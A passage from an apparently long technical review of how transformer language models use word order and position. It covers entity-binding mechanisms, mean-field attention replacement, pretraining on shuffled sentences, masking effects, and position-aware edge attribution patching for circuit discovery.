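The causal mask explains why a model would use the reflexive mechanism, even though needing a pointer to the answer to find the answer seems circular. To answer "Who has the jam?" with the lexical mechanism, the model would need the vector at "Joe" to contain a record of "jam". The mask prevents this because "jam" comes after "Joe".

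However, the vector at "jam" can store a pointer to "Joe". The "jam" in the question copies this pointer from the first "jam" and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Joe". The lexical pointer doesn't need this extra step, because it uses the item already named in the question.

Further experiments that blocked attention support this difference. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% after the question's item was blocked from attending to both its earlier copy and the token after that copy in layers 8 to 12. When the answer was in the middle of a three-item group, accuracy was still 90% with the question's item blocked from attending to any item in the list, in all layers.

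### Prompts on which the mechanisms disagree

The three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question, so correct answers can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts such as this one:

| | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
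| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the source prompt, took the last token's vector at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the original prompt. If the vector points to the second group, the model should answer "jam". If it points to "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the patch had no effect.

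The model might also have answered "pie" because the patched vector already contained the finished answer. To check, the researchers changed the source answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. So at the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer that works only if its target is in the text. The result one layer later also shows that the model can name an item missing from the text.

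The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. Most tasks had three items in each group, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument, and the main experiments used 20 groups.

### The middle of the list

When the patched vector pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer. When it pointed to a group in the middle, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Models mainly used the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first in its group, the lexical one if it came last, and both if it came in the middle.

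Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms were near misses, taken from a group close to the place the vector pointed to. Position therefore had more influence than the 20% suggests. The same caution applies to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which compares models with different position encodings using the ratio

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R}$$

where $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the shares of positional, lexical and reflexive answers. If near misses count as unexplained, the ratio understates the effect of position in the middle of a list.

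Position alone explained answers well in earlier studies partly because their lists were short. In a list of two groups, each group is at one end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the 20-group texts hardly changed this pattern, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens.

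Probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's vectors, but the vectors for the middle groups overlapped. Similarly, GPT-2 small's regions for list positions broke up in longer lists.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler, such as "this is a known fact", between groups. Making the text ten times longer made little difference to the mix of mechanisms. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the position signal had almost vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first group. They suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts, but they didn't test whether it causes those failures on ordinary documents.

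### How well a mixture predicts the answers

To predict how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the item in group $i$ a score that adds all three:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The numbers $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width, $\sigma$, depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add a learned weight to the score of a single group, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

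The positional curve gets lower as it widens, so the other mechanisms can outweigh it in the middle of the list. Suppose $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 7.5 and the lexical mechanism adds 2 points to a distant group. With $\sigma=1$, the positional mechanism adds 3.0 points at its peak, making the group there about 2.7 times as probable as the lexical one. With $\sigma=3$, it adds only 1.0 point at its peak, and the lexical group is about 2.7 times as probable. The group at the positional peak also scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, which leads the model to choose a nearby group by mistake.

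They fitted the equation to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B on the music task. The table shows how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Account | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Position only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
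| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All but lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact positional account does worse than equal probabilities because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one. Replacing it with a bell curve raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. More than half of the improvement comes from allowing the position signal to be imprecise.

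A purely positional account mispredicts many answers in the middle of a long list, where the model picks the group containing a particular item instead of the group at the position the vector points to. A purely token-based account fails when the vector points to the first or last group, because the model then picks the group at that position even though the item is in another one. It also doesn't explain why errors cluster around the position the vector points to.

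Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged 150 patched runs for each combination of places and compared only the probabilities of items in the list. Averages are easier to predict than single answers, so the scores don't mean that the equation predicts 95% of individual answers. The equation also adds the mechanisms together, although the patched runs showed some interaction between them. For example, the lexical signal became stronger near the positional one and weaker near the reflexive one. Scores were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks, ranging from 0.92 to 0.95.

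When two mechanisms pointed to the same item, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose it. When the lexical or reflexive pointer had no target in the text, the model relied on the imprecise position signal instead.

### Different training and richer texts

How much a model relies on position rather than content may depend on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of patching to lists of up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images mainly matched content. Adding noise to the text-only training increased content matching, but the model still relied mainly on position. The difference between the models challenges the suggestion by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that language models share one universal strategy. *Seeing to Generalize* also warns that binding by position tends to fail on texts longer than those in training.

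A single ordinal number also isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts that give facts such as where people were born and where they live now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a plane in which one direction orders the people and another orders the relations. The two directions form a grid, and each fact occupies a cell in it.

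Each question gave one example and asked the model to continue the pattern. If Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the model should complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to" with "Berlin". Shifting the vector at "Perm" by one place along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for Jose's next relation. Disturbing vectors within the plane reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

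The first person's description sets the order of relations along the relation direction, and the grid stayed much the same when later people's facts came in a different order. Relations with similar meanings also had similar places in the grid, so meaning affects the apparent ordinal number. Dai and colleagues chose questions that the model couldn't answer by matching words alone, and they didn't measure how the grid competes with lexical or reflexive retrieval.

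### A small model that separates slots from contents

Matching items by their position in a list lets a model apply a rule to new items. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced this process in a small transformer whose two-layer encoder reads the prompt and whose two-layer decoder writes the answer. Each prompt assigns colours to letters and shows by example how a function rearranges them.

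Suppose A stands for red, B for blue and D for pink. The model is given the example "B S D = pink blue pink", where S is a function, and has to work out "A S B". A slot is a symbol's place within a three-symbol expression like these.

| Step | What the model works out |
|---|---|
| Unbind the example | "pink blue pink" comes from D, B and D, which are in slots 3, 1 and 3 |
| Bind the new items | in the question, red is in slot 1 and blue is in slot 3 |
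| Produce the answer | slots 3, 1 and 3 now give "blue red blue" |

B is in slot 1 in the example and slot 3 in the question, so the model has to keep the slot separate from the letter. The model solved 94% of test problems, which combined functions and colours in ways that hadn't occurred in training. Linear probes detected no separate representation of which function the prompt used. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model reads the order of slots from the example rather than storing the rule as a concept.

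Two heads appear to supply the slot numbers in the example. At a colour such as the first "pink", one head retrieves the position of D and the other retrieves the position of S. A later head can compare these positions to find that D is in slot 3. Removing either of the two earlier heads disrupted the slot information.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model uses slots to choose its answer by swapping the position information of A and B in one of the heads that carry it. The main output head then attended to blue instead of red, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling positions didn't cause this systematic switch. The swap didn't reverse every answer, probably because other heads do the same job.

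A second model with more layers, trained on functions of up to five items, reached 96% accuracy with a similar circuit. The original model handles new letters and colours but not a new layout. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", its accuracy fell to chance, because it always treats the second symbol as the function.

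## What models lose when word order is removed

Circuit studies show how a model uses word order for one task. Researchers measure how much order matters for predicting text in general by removing it and seeing how much worse the predictions get. They can replace attention with an average that ignores order, shuffle the text, or train a model without position vectors.

### Replacing attention with its average

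Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) report the closest test of token-only attention in trained language models in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They ran each model on about 2 million tokens of web text. For every head, they computed $W_{st}$, the average attention that a query from token $s$ gives to token $t$, over the texts that contain $t$ up to that point. They also computed $\mu_t$, the average of the value vectors that the head reads from token $t$.

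They then replaced the head's output in new texts with one computed from these averages. If no token occurs twice, the replacement is

$$\hat z = \sum_t \hat A_t\,\mu_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_u W_{su}}$$

where $t$ and $u$ run over the tokens in the text so far. Adler and colleagues call this the head's mean field. It is a form of token-only attention, because the weights $\hat A_t$ are what a softmax would produce from a fixed table of scores $\ln W_{st}$. Shuffling the context changed $\hat z$ by less than one part in a million.

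A perfect previous-token head shows what the average loses. Suppose the text is "a king of France lived in the", and the query comes from "the". The values of $W$ are invented:

| Token | Average attention $W$ | Mean-field weight | Real weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 |
| a, king, France, lived (each) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both "of" and "in" often come just before "the", so the average splits the attention between them. The real head attends only to "in".

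Averages are unreliable for rare tokens, so Adler and colleagues replaced attention only where the query was one of the 1,000 most common tokens, which covers about 65% of positions. When a replaced head attended to a rarer token, it received one vector shared by all rare tokens.

### The gap through training

Adler and colleagues made this replacement in every head of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of new text at 19 checkpoints from each model's training. The gap is the loss with mean fields minus the normal loss, in nats. A gap of 1 nat means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability, on a geometric average.

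For roughly the first 100 training steps, the gap was within a few thousandths of a nat of zero in all three models. Their loss fell by more than three nats over the same period, but nothing they learned from the replaced heads depended on word order.

The early models still may not have made good use of an unordered bag of tokens. Replacing a head that contributes little has little effect, and a model can learn which tokens tend to follow the current one without using attention at all. A head's average attention varied between tokens by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, as random weights would produce, and by a factor of more than 20 at the end.

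The gap began to open around step 128 and widened steeply from step 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The timing was the same in all three models. In the smallest one, Adler and colleagues also compared each head's departure from its mean field with how strongly it behaved like an induction head. The two measures were uncorrelated up to step 256. Their correlation reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 while induction heads were forming. Since the gap began to open well before then, induction is probably not its only cause.

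The gap continued to grow afterwards. The table shows its size at the latest point in a comparison that also included OLMo-2-7B, a model with a different design and training data:

| Model | Normal loss | Gap | Reduction in the right token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.85 | 2.49 | 12-fold |
| Pythia-12B | 2.65 | 2.81 | 17-fold |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.41 | 2.66 | 14-fold |

In a separate test on 60 ordinary texts, the gap was 2.36 nats for both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B after full training.

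The three models in the table differ about eightfold in size, but when mean fields replaced attention, their losses were all between 4.93 and 5.45 nats. The larger models' advantage therefore comes mostly from computation that the mean fields leave out. Replacing attention at more positions widened the gap, so these figures understate how much replacing it everywhere would raise the loss.

### Why the gap overstates the value of order

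The mean field removes context as well as position. For one head and one text, the error has two parts:

$$z-\hat z = \sum_t (A_t-\hat A_t)\,v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,(v_t-\mu_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the head's real attention to token $t$, and $v_t$ is the value it reads from that token in this text. The first sum is nonzero when the head attends to unusual places, as an induction head does. The second is nonzero when a token's value differs from its average because of the surrounding text.

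When "bank" follows "river", the vector at "bank" may reflect "river" by the middle layers, but the mean field replaces its value with the average for all uses of "bank". This loses information that doesn't depend on exact order. A two-layer model with token-only attention could still pass information from an earlier "river" to "bank", wherever "river" appeared. Rare tokens also share one vector, so the mean field loses which rare token is present. The mean field is therefore more restrictive than token-only attention, and the gap can't be attributed to position alone.

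Adler and colleagues also shuffled the context and left the model unchanged, which comes closer to isolating order. They used four kinds of prompt: random tokens followed by a partial repeat, five examples of a task such as giving antonyms, ordinary web text, and random tokens without a repeat. The numbers are increases in loss, in nats:

| Prompt | GPT-2 small, mean field | GPT-2 small, shuffled | Gemma-2-2B, mean field | Gemma-2-2B, shuffled |
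|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Five examples of a task | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens, no repeat | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

The order of random tokens doesn't help predict the next one, and the small effects of shuffling them are consistent with zero. But the mean-field replacement raised Gemma's loss on these prompts by 2.00 nats, almost as much as on ordinary text, and lowered the loss in GPT-2 small. The replacement can therefore raise or lower a model's loss for reasons unrelated to word order. Random tokens may exaggerate this effect, because the averages it uses come from ordinary text.

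The increase in loss from randomly shuffling a model's context is an upper limit on how much word order helps prediction, because the best predictor that ignores order would do at least as well as the model does on shuffled text. This limit is about 2.5 nats for GPT-2 small on these texts and 2.7 for Gemma. The true value may be much lower, because shuffling also disrupts a model trained on normal text, for example by making its previous-token heads record the wrong neighbours.

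The last token stayed in place in this test. That may explain why the loss rose much less than the roughly 7 nats Haviv and colleagues found when they shuffled all the tokens before the one to be predicted.

### Heads that write a position tag

The mean field also helped identify heads that handle position. Adler and colleagues averaged each head's real and mean-field outputs for every query token, then ranked the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by the difference between the two averages. Five of the top seven were positional, four in the second layer and one in the third.

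Previous-token heads depend on position but ranked near the bottom, so a low rank doesn't mean that a head ignores position. The mean field often mispredicts such a head's attention in a single text, as in the "of" and "in" example. These errors cancel out over many texts because the head's average attention reflects how often each token comes before the query.

Adler and colleagues compared each of the five heads' outputs for the same query token at different places in the text. After they subtracted the average output for that token, a smooth function of the query's absolute index explained 90% to 99% of the remaining variation. A linear model could also predict the index from the output with an $R^2$ of about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect and shuffled indices gave about 0.

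The heads encode absolute position rather than distance. One of them usually attends to the token just before the query, so if it encoded distance, its output would hardly change along the text. Its output did change, and a linear function of GPT-2's position vectors explained 67% of the variation. For another head, which attends over a wide range of distances, the position vectors explained 66% of the variation in output and distance explained 26%. Using both was no better than using the position vectors alone.

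The other three heads attend mainly to the start token, whose value vector is the same wherever the query stands. The index affects how much attention the start token receives:

$$z_p \approx a(p)\,v_{\text{start}} + \text{contributions from other tokens}$$

The position vectors predicted $a(p)$, the attention that a query at index $p$ gives to the start token, with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.996. Each head therefore uses the start token's value as a fixed reference and adds more or less of it depending on the index. Changes in $a(p)$ explained 23% to 41% of the variation in the heads' outputs, and most of the rest came from shifts in attention among nearby tokens. Altogether, 61% to 65% of the variation was a linear function of the position vectors.

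This resembles both the $1/t$ count from the causal mask and the signal that GPT-2 small uses to predict acronyms. Attention to the start token decreases at later positions in two of the heads, as in the $1/t$ count, but increases in the third, which must therefore use position information in its input vectors.

In their main discussion, Adler and colleagues describe all five heads as writing the position of the token they attend to, but their detailed measurements track the query's own index. Three of the heads attend to the start token, so their attended position is almost always 0 and can't account for the variation.

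The tags mostly repeat the position information in new directions. Between 0.2% and 19% of their variation lies in the directions that hold nearly all the variation of the original position vectors. Removing the tags from the five heads' outputs raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 nats for removing the same directions from other heads in the second layer and 0.0011 nats for removing random directions. Removing the tags raised the loss most, by 0.028 nats, when the next token was part of a number.

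The model therefore uses the tags, but they account for little of its performance. Removing them leaves the original position vectors and the causal mask in place, so the small effect doesn't measure how much position information matters overall. Gemma-2-2B has no similar group of early heads, as expected for a rotary model.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* that word order in training data hardly matters. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words and can attend in both directions. Each version had 125 million parameters and learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles. For one version, they shuffled the words of every sentence so that no word kept its place. Another was trained on normal text but had no position vectors.

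They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on labelled examples of each task. The fine-tuning examples had normal word order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes a model that was fine-tuned without any earlier training:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | No position vectors | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a text is positive (SST-2) | 93.75 | 90.41 | 83.21 | 82.00 |
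| Judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 92.45 | 89.05 | 77.59 | 62.17 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 86.08 | 82.64 | 63.35 | 65.70 |
| Recognise paraphrases despite swapped words (PAWS) | 94.49 | 89.69 | 57.22 | 56.62 |

Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points. Keeping runs of four words together reduced the drop to 1.3 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that much of what such models gain from their early training comes from learning which words occur together.

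The model trained on shuffled sentences still had position vectors, so it could learn to use word order during fine-tuning. The model without position vectors is the fairer comparison with token-only attention, and it did far worse. On PAWS, it was barely better than a model with no pretraining. Because of the symmetry shown at the start, it must give the same answer for every arrangement of the same tokens. In tasks with two sentences, it also can't determine which words belong to which sentence.

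To find out what the models had learned from fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the words in the fine-tuning examples, then tested the models on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, so those tasks need little information about word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks. The three that depended most on order were a test of grammatical acceptability, a small inference test and PAWS. The models had therefore learned to use order for these tasks during fine-tuning.

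### How order survived the shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled sentences also retained clues to the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If a name such as "Ralph" splits into "R" and "alph", the two pieces stay together in the right order wherever the name lands. A model can learn from such cases that neighbouring positions are related.

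Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs when shuffled. If every word must move, the three-word sentence "A B C" can become only "B C A", which keeps the pair "B C", or "C A B", which keeps "A B". A two-word sentence is always reversed, so its order can be recovered completely.

Sentence length provides a weaker clue, because some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences. To isolate this effect, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on sentences of randomly drawn words. The position vectors developed a meaningful pattern when short and long sentences drew from different word frequencies, but not when every sentence drew from the same ones.

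Linear probes trained on 10,000 examples predicted which of two words came first in a normal sentence. Their accuracy was 80.4% for the model trained on normal text, 71.8% for the one trained on shuffled text and 50.2% for the one without position vectors. The test sentences were in normal order and the model trained on shuffled text received a position vector with every word, so the probe could have recovered the order from what remained of those vectors. The results therefore don't show that this model had learned normal English word order. An untrained model with position vectors would be a useful control.

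The attention patterns are better evidence of what training changed. Even in its first layer, the model trained on shuffled sentences tended to attend to neighbouring tokens. The model without position vectors spread its attention much more uniformly.

### Why more hidden words make position matter

The number of hidden words also affects how much a model needs position information. Without position vectors, all the gaps in a sentence start with the same vector, so by the symmetry argument for the two copies of "the", the model must make the same prediction at every gap.

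Suppose "bites" and "man" are hidden in "dog bites man". Even if the model identifies both missing words, it can't assign them to the right gaps. The best it can do is give each word a probability of one half at both gaps, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per gap. With $k$ different missing words, the loss is at least $\ln k$ nats per gap. This problem doesn't arise when only one word is hidden.

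Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, used an artificial language to test the effect of the number of hidden words. The language's grammar has fixed probabilities, so they could calculate the true probability of each hidden word, both from the ordered context and from the same words without their order. They trained BERT models, which also fill in hidden words, with and without position vectors.

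When one token was hidden, the models with and without position vectors performed similarly, and knowing the order of the context made little difference to the true probabilities. Order made a larger difference as more tokens were hidden. The model with position vectors stayed close to the true probabilities given the ordered context, while the model without them stayed close to those given the unordered words, so it had not recovered the order from word content.

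The result helps explain why models that fill in many gaps did so badly without position encodings in Haviv and colleagues' experiments. Lasri and colleagues warn that comparing such models with ones that predict a single next token can mislead if the two kinds predict different numbers of tokens.

The finding that predicting a single missing word hardly requires word order may not apply to English. The phrases "the dog that chased the cats" and "the cats that chased the dog" contain the same words, but only the first should be followed by "was" rather than "were". Sinha and colleagues tested sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb, hiding only the verb and comparing its singular and plural forms. The model trained on normal text chose the correct form 91.2% of the time, and the model trained on shuffled sentences did so 59.0% of the time; chance is 50%. The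 test involved no fine-tuning, so the model trained on shuffled sentences could not learn normal word order first.

### What a benchmark can reveal about word order

A benchmark can show that a model has lost word order only if some of its answers depend on order. Let $B$ be the bag of tokens in a test example and $y$ the answer. A model that sees only the bag has to give the same answer to every example with that bag, so its highest possible accuracy is

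$$\sum_B P(B)\,\max_y P(y\mid B)$$

Suppose the words alone determine the answer in 90% of a test's examples. The other 10% come in pairs that contain the same words in different orders and have opposite answers. A model that ignores order can get all of the 90% right and half of the rest, for a total of 95%, so losing word order completely would lower a perfect score by only 5 points. If the whole test consisted of such pairs, accuracy could not exceed 50%. The limits that Cho and colleagues calculated for addition follow the same principle.

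Models trained on shuffled sentences lose only a few points on standard tests, but shuffling the text given to a finished model raises its next-token prediction loss by more than 2 nats. Differences in the tasks and the training explain most of this apparent conflict. The tests often require only judging which words are present, while predicting the next token requires choosing among thousands of possibilities. The finished model also has no chance to adapt to shuffled text. The small drop for models trained on shuffled sentences is partly due to the word order they could learn from later.

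Ravishankar and colleagues evaluated the same RoBERTa models on harder tasks. The table gives accuracy, except for the two reading tests, which use F1, a score that combines how many of the given answers are right with how many of the right answers are found:

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
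| Answer questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Fill in a missing name from a passage (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Find what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Harder pronoun problems (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Training on shuffled text lowered scores by less than 2 points on COPA and MultiRC but by more than 12 on ReCoRD. Fine-tuning the models on normal text did not restore everything that shuffled training had removed. MultiRC seems to depend more on word order under its stricter measure, which requires every answer to a question to be right. That score fell from 21.9 to 15.0.

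The pronoun problems show why knowing which words a sentence contains is not enough. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" means Sid. Swapping the names leaves the words the same but makes Mark the right answer. On the Winograd schemas, the model trained on shuffled sentences did no better than the one without position vectors. Both scored slightly below a model trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which reached 65.1%.

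Much of the performance drop from shuffling came on ReCoRD and WinoGrande. Both datasets had also been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from simple word associations, so the remaining examples are less likely to be solvable from the words alone.

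## Errors in interpretability when position is ignored

Researchers can miss the role of word order when they analyse a model, even if the model uses order well. Most automatic methods for finding circuits add up a component's effects over all the tokens in a prompt, which hides whether an effect came from a name, a comma or the last word. Position here usually means a token's place in the prompt or its role, such as "second name".

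### Edge attribution patching

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand and recorded which tokens each head attends from and to. Automatic circuit discovery instead scores every edge, a connection through which one component receives another's output. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, and patching them one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each.

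Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It needs two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients, as *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains. For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z_u^*$ its output on an altered prompt. Let $M$ be the measure of success, usually the logit difference. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

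$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

The gradient $\nabla_v M$ gives the change in $M$ for a small change in the input of $v$. If patching raises one coordinate by 2 and $M$ falls by 0.5 per unit, the estimated change in $M$ is −1. This linear estimate fails if the gradient is zero at the original prompt but a larger change in the input would affect $M$. The EAP-IG variant reduces this problem by accumulating gradients along a path between the two inputs.

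Each component has a separate output at every token, so the formula gives a score $g_t(e)$ for each position $t$. The common next step is to add them up:

$$g(e) = \sum_t g_t(e)$$

The method then keeps or drops the edge at all positions together.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Summing can hide a large effect or exaggerate the importance of many small ones. The table shows three imaginary edges:

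| Edge | Scores at single positions | Plain sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 and −99 | 1 | 199 | 100 |
| B | 6 at each of twenty positions | 120 | 120 | 6 |
| C | 100 at one position | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plain sum ranks edge A last because its two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of only 1. Removing A everywhere might therefore hardly change the model's answer, but a circuit without A would leave out two of the strongest effects in the computation.

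Edge B ranks above C although none of B's effects is larger than 6. If the effects really add up, 120 is a fair measure of B's total influence. It overestimates B only if the aim is to find the few positions where a small circuit has most of its effect.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by three totals over the prompts $x$:

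$$T_{\text{net}} = \sum_x\Big|\sum_t g_{x,t}\Big|, \qquad T_{\text{size}} = \sum_x\sum_t |g_{x,t}|, \qquad T_{\text{max}} = \sum_x \max_t |g_{x,t}|$$

Effects at different positions can cancel in $T_{\text{net}}$ but not in $T_{\text{size}}$, so differences between these two rankings measure cancellation. Many small effects can add up in $T_{\text{size}}$ but not in $T_{\text{max}}$, so differences between those rankings measure overestimation. As a control, Haklay and colleagues compared rankings that used the same total on different subsets of the data. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that differed:

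| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

If the top 1% contained 100 edges, about 17 would change with the choice of total, compared with about 4 with the choice of prompts. The rankings differ most on the highest-scoring edges, which are the ones that end up in small circuits. Determining which ranking is better would require testing how well the resulting circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

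### Scoring edges at each position

The basic formula works only for edges whose two ends are at the same token. Haklay and colleagues extended it to edges between different tokens, which they call crossing edges. When a head at position $t$ reads from an earlier position $t'$, it uses the query at $t$ and the key and value at $t'$. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores the query, key and value separately.

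To score a key, for example, the method replaces only that key with the one from the altered prompt and recomputes the head's output $z_{h,t}$, including the softmax. It then multiplies the change by the gradient at that output:

$$g \approx (z^*_{h,t} - z_{h,t})\cdot\nabla_{z_{h,t}}M$$

Suppose a head scores two earlier tokens 2 and 0, so that they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the altered key lowers the higher score to 0, both weights become 0.5, and the method takes this shift into account. Replacing a value leaves the weights as they were and changes the output by

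$$z^*_{h,t}-z_{h,t} = a_{tt'}\,(v^*_{t'}-v_{t'})\,W_O$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's result into the residual stream. The query case changes only the match between position $t$ and the one key at $t'$. PEAP can therefore show whether an earlier token matters because of what the head copies from it or because of how it attracts the head's attention.

Separating positions makes the search much larger. For the indirect-object prompts, the graph averaged about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

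To build a circuit, the method starts from the output at the last token and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the method removes any components that have no path back to the input.

### Schemas for prompts of different length

Scores for single positions are easy to average over prompts that all have the same layout. Otherwise, token 4 may be a name in one prompt and "and" in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same series of phrases, called spans. For the indirect-object example, their hand-written schema is

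"When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to"

A span can contain any number of tokens. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can fill the same span. Position then means a phrase's role and its order among the other phrases, and no longer a token's index. For an edge between two spans, the score is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

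Here $D$ is the set of prompts, and $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level edges in prompt $x$ that connect those two spans.

The formula adds positive and negative scores within a span and across prompts, so some can still cancel out. A long span can also collect many small effects. Schemas reduce both problems most when each important token has its own span.

Because writing schemas by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, Haklay and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them and apply them to each prompt. Claude proposed three schemas from groups of five prompts and then merged them. In one version, it also received a mask marking the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. The researchers made the mask by multiplying each token's embedding by the gradient of $M$ at that embedding and measuring the size of the result.

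They ran this process three times for each setting and kept the run with the most valid divisions. In those runs, 92% to 100% of prompts had every token in exactly one span and the spans in the right order. A person who applied the same schemas agreed with 82% to 100% of the spans. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o produced too many invalid divisions to be usable.

### How faithful the circuits were

The tests covered three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and another 500 for evaluating it. GPT-2 small completed indirect-object prompts and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 41. Llama-3-8B had to find what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". For this task, the researchers kept only prompts where the model wrongly chose the answer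 that matched a gender stereotype.

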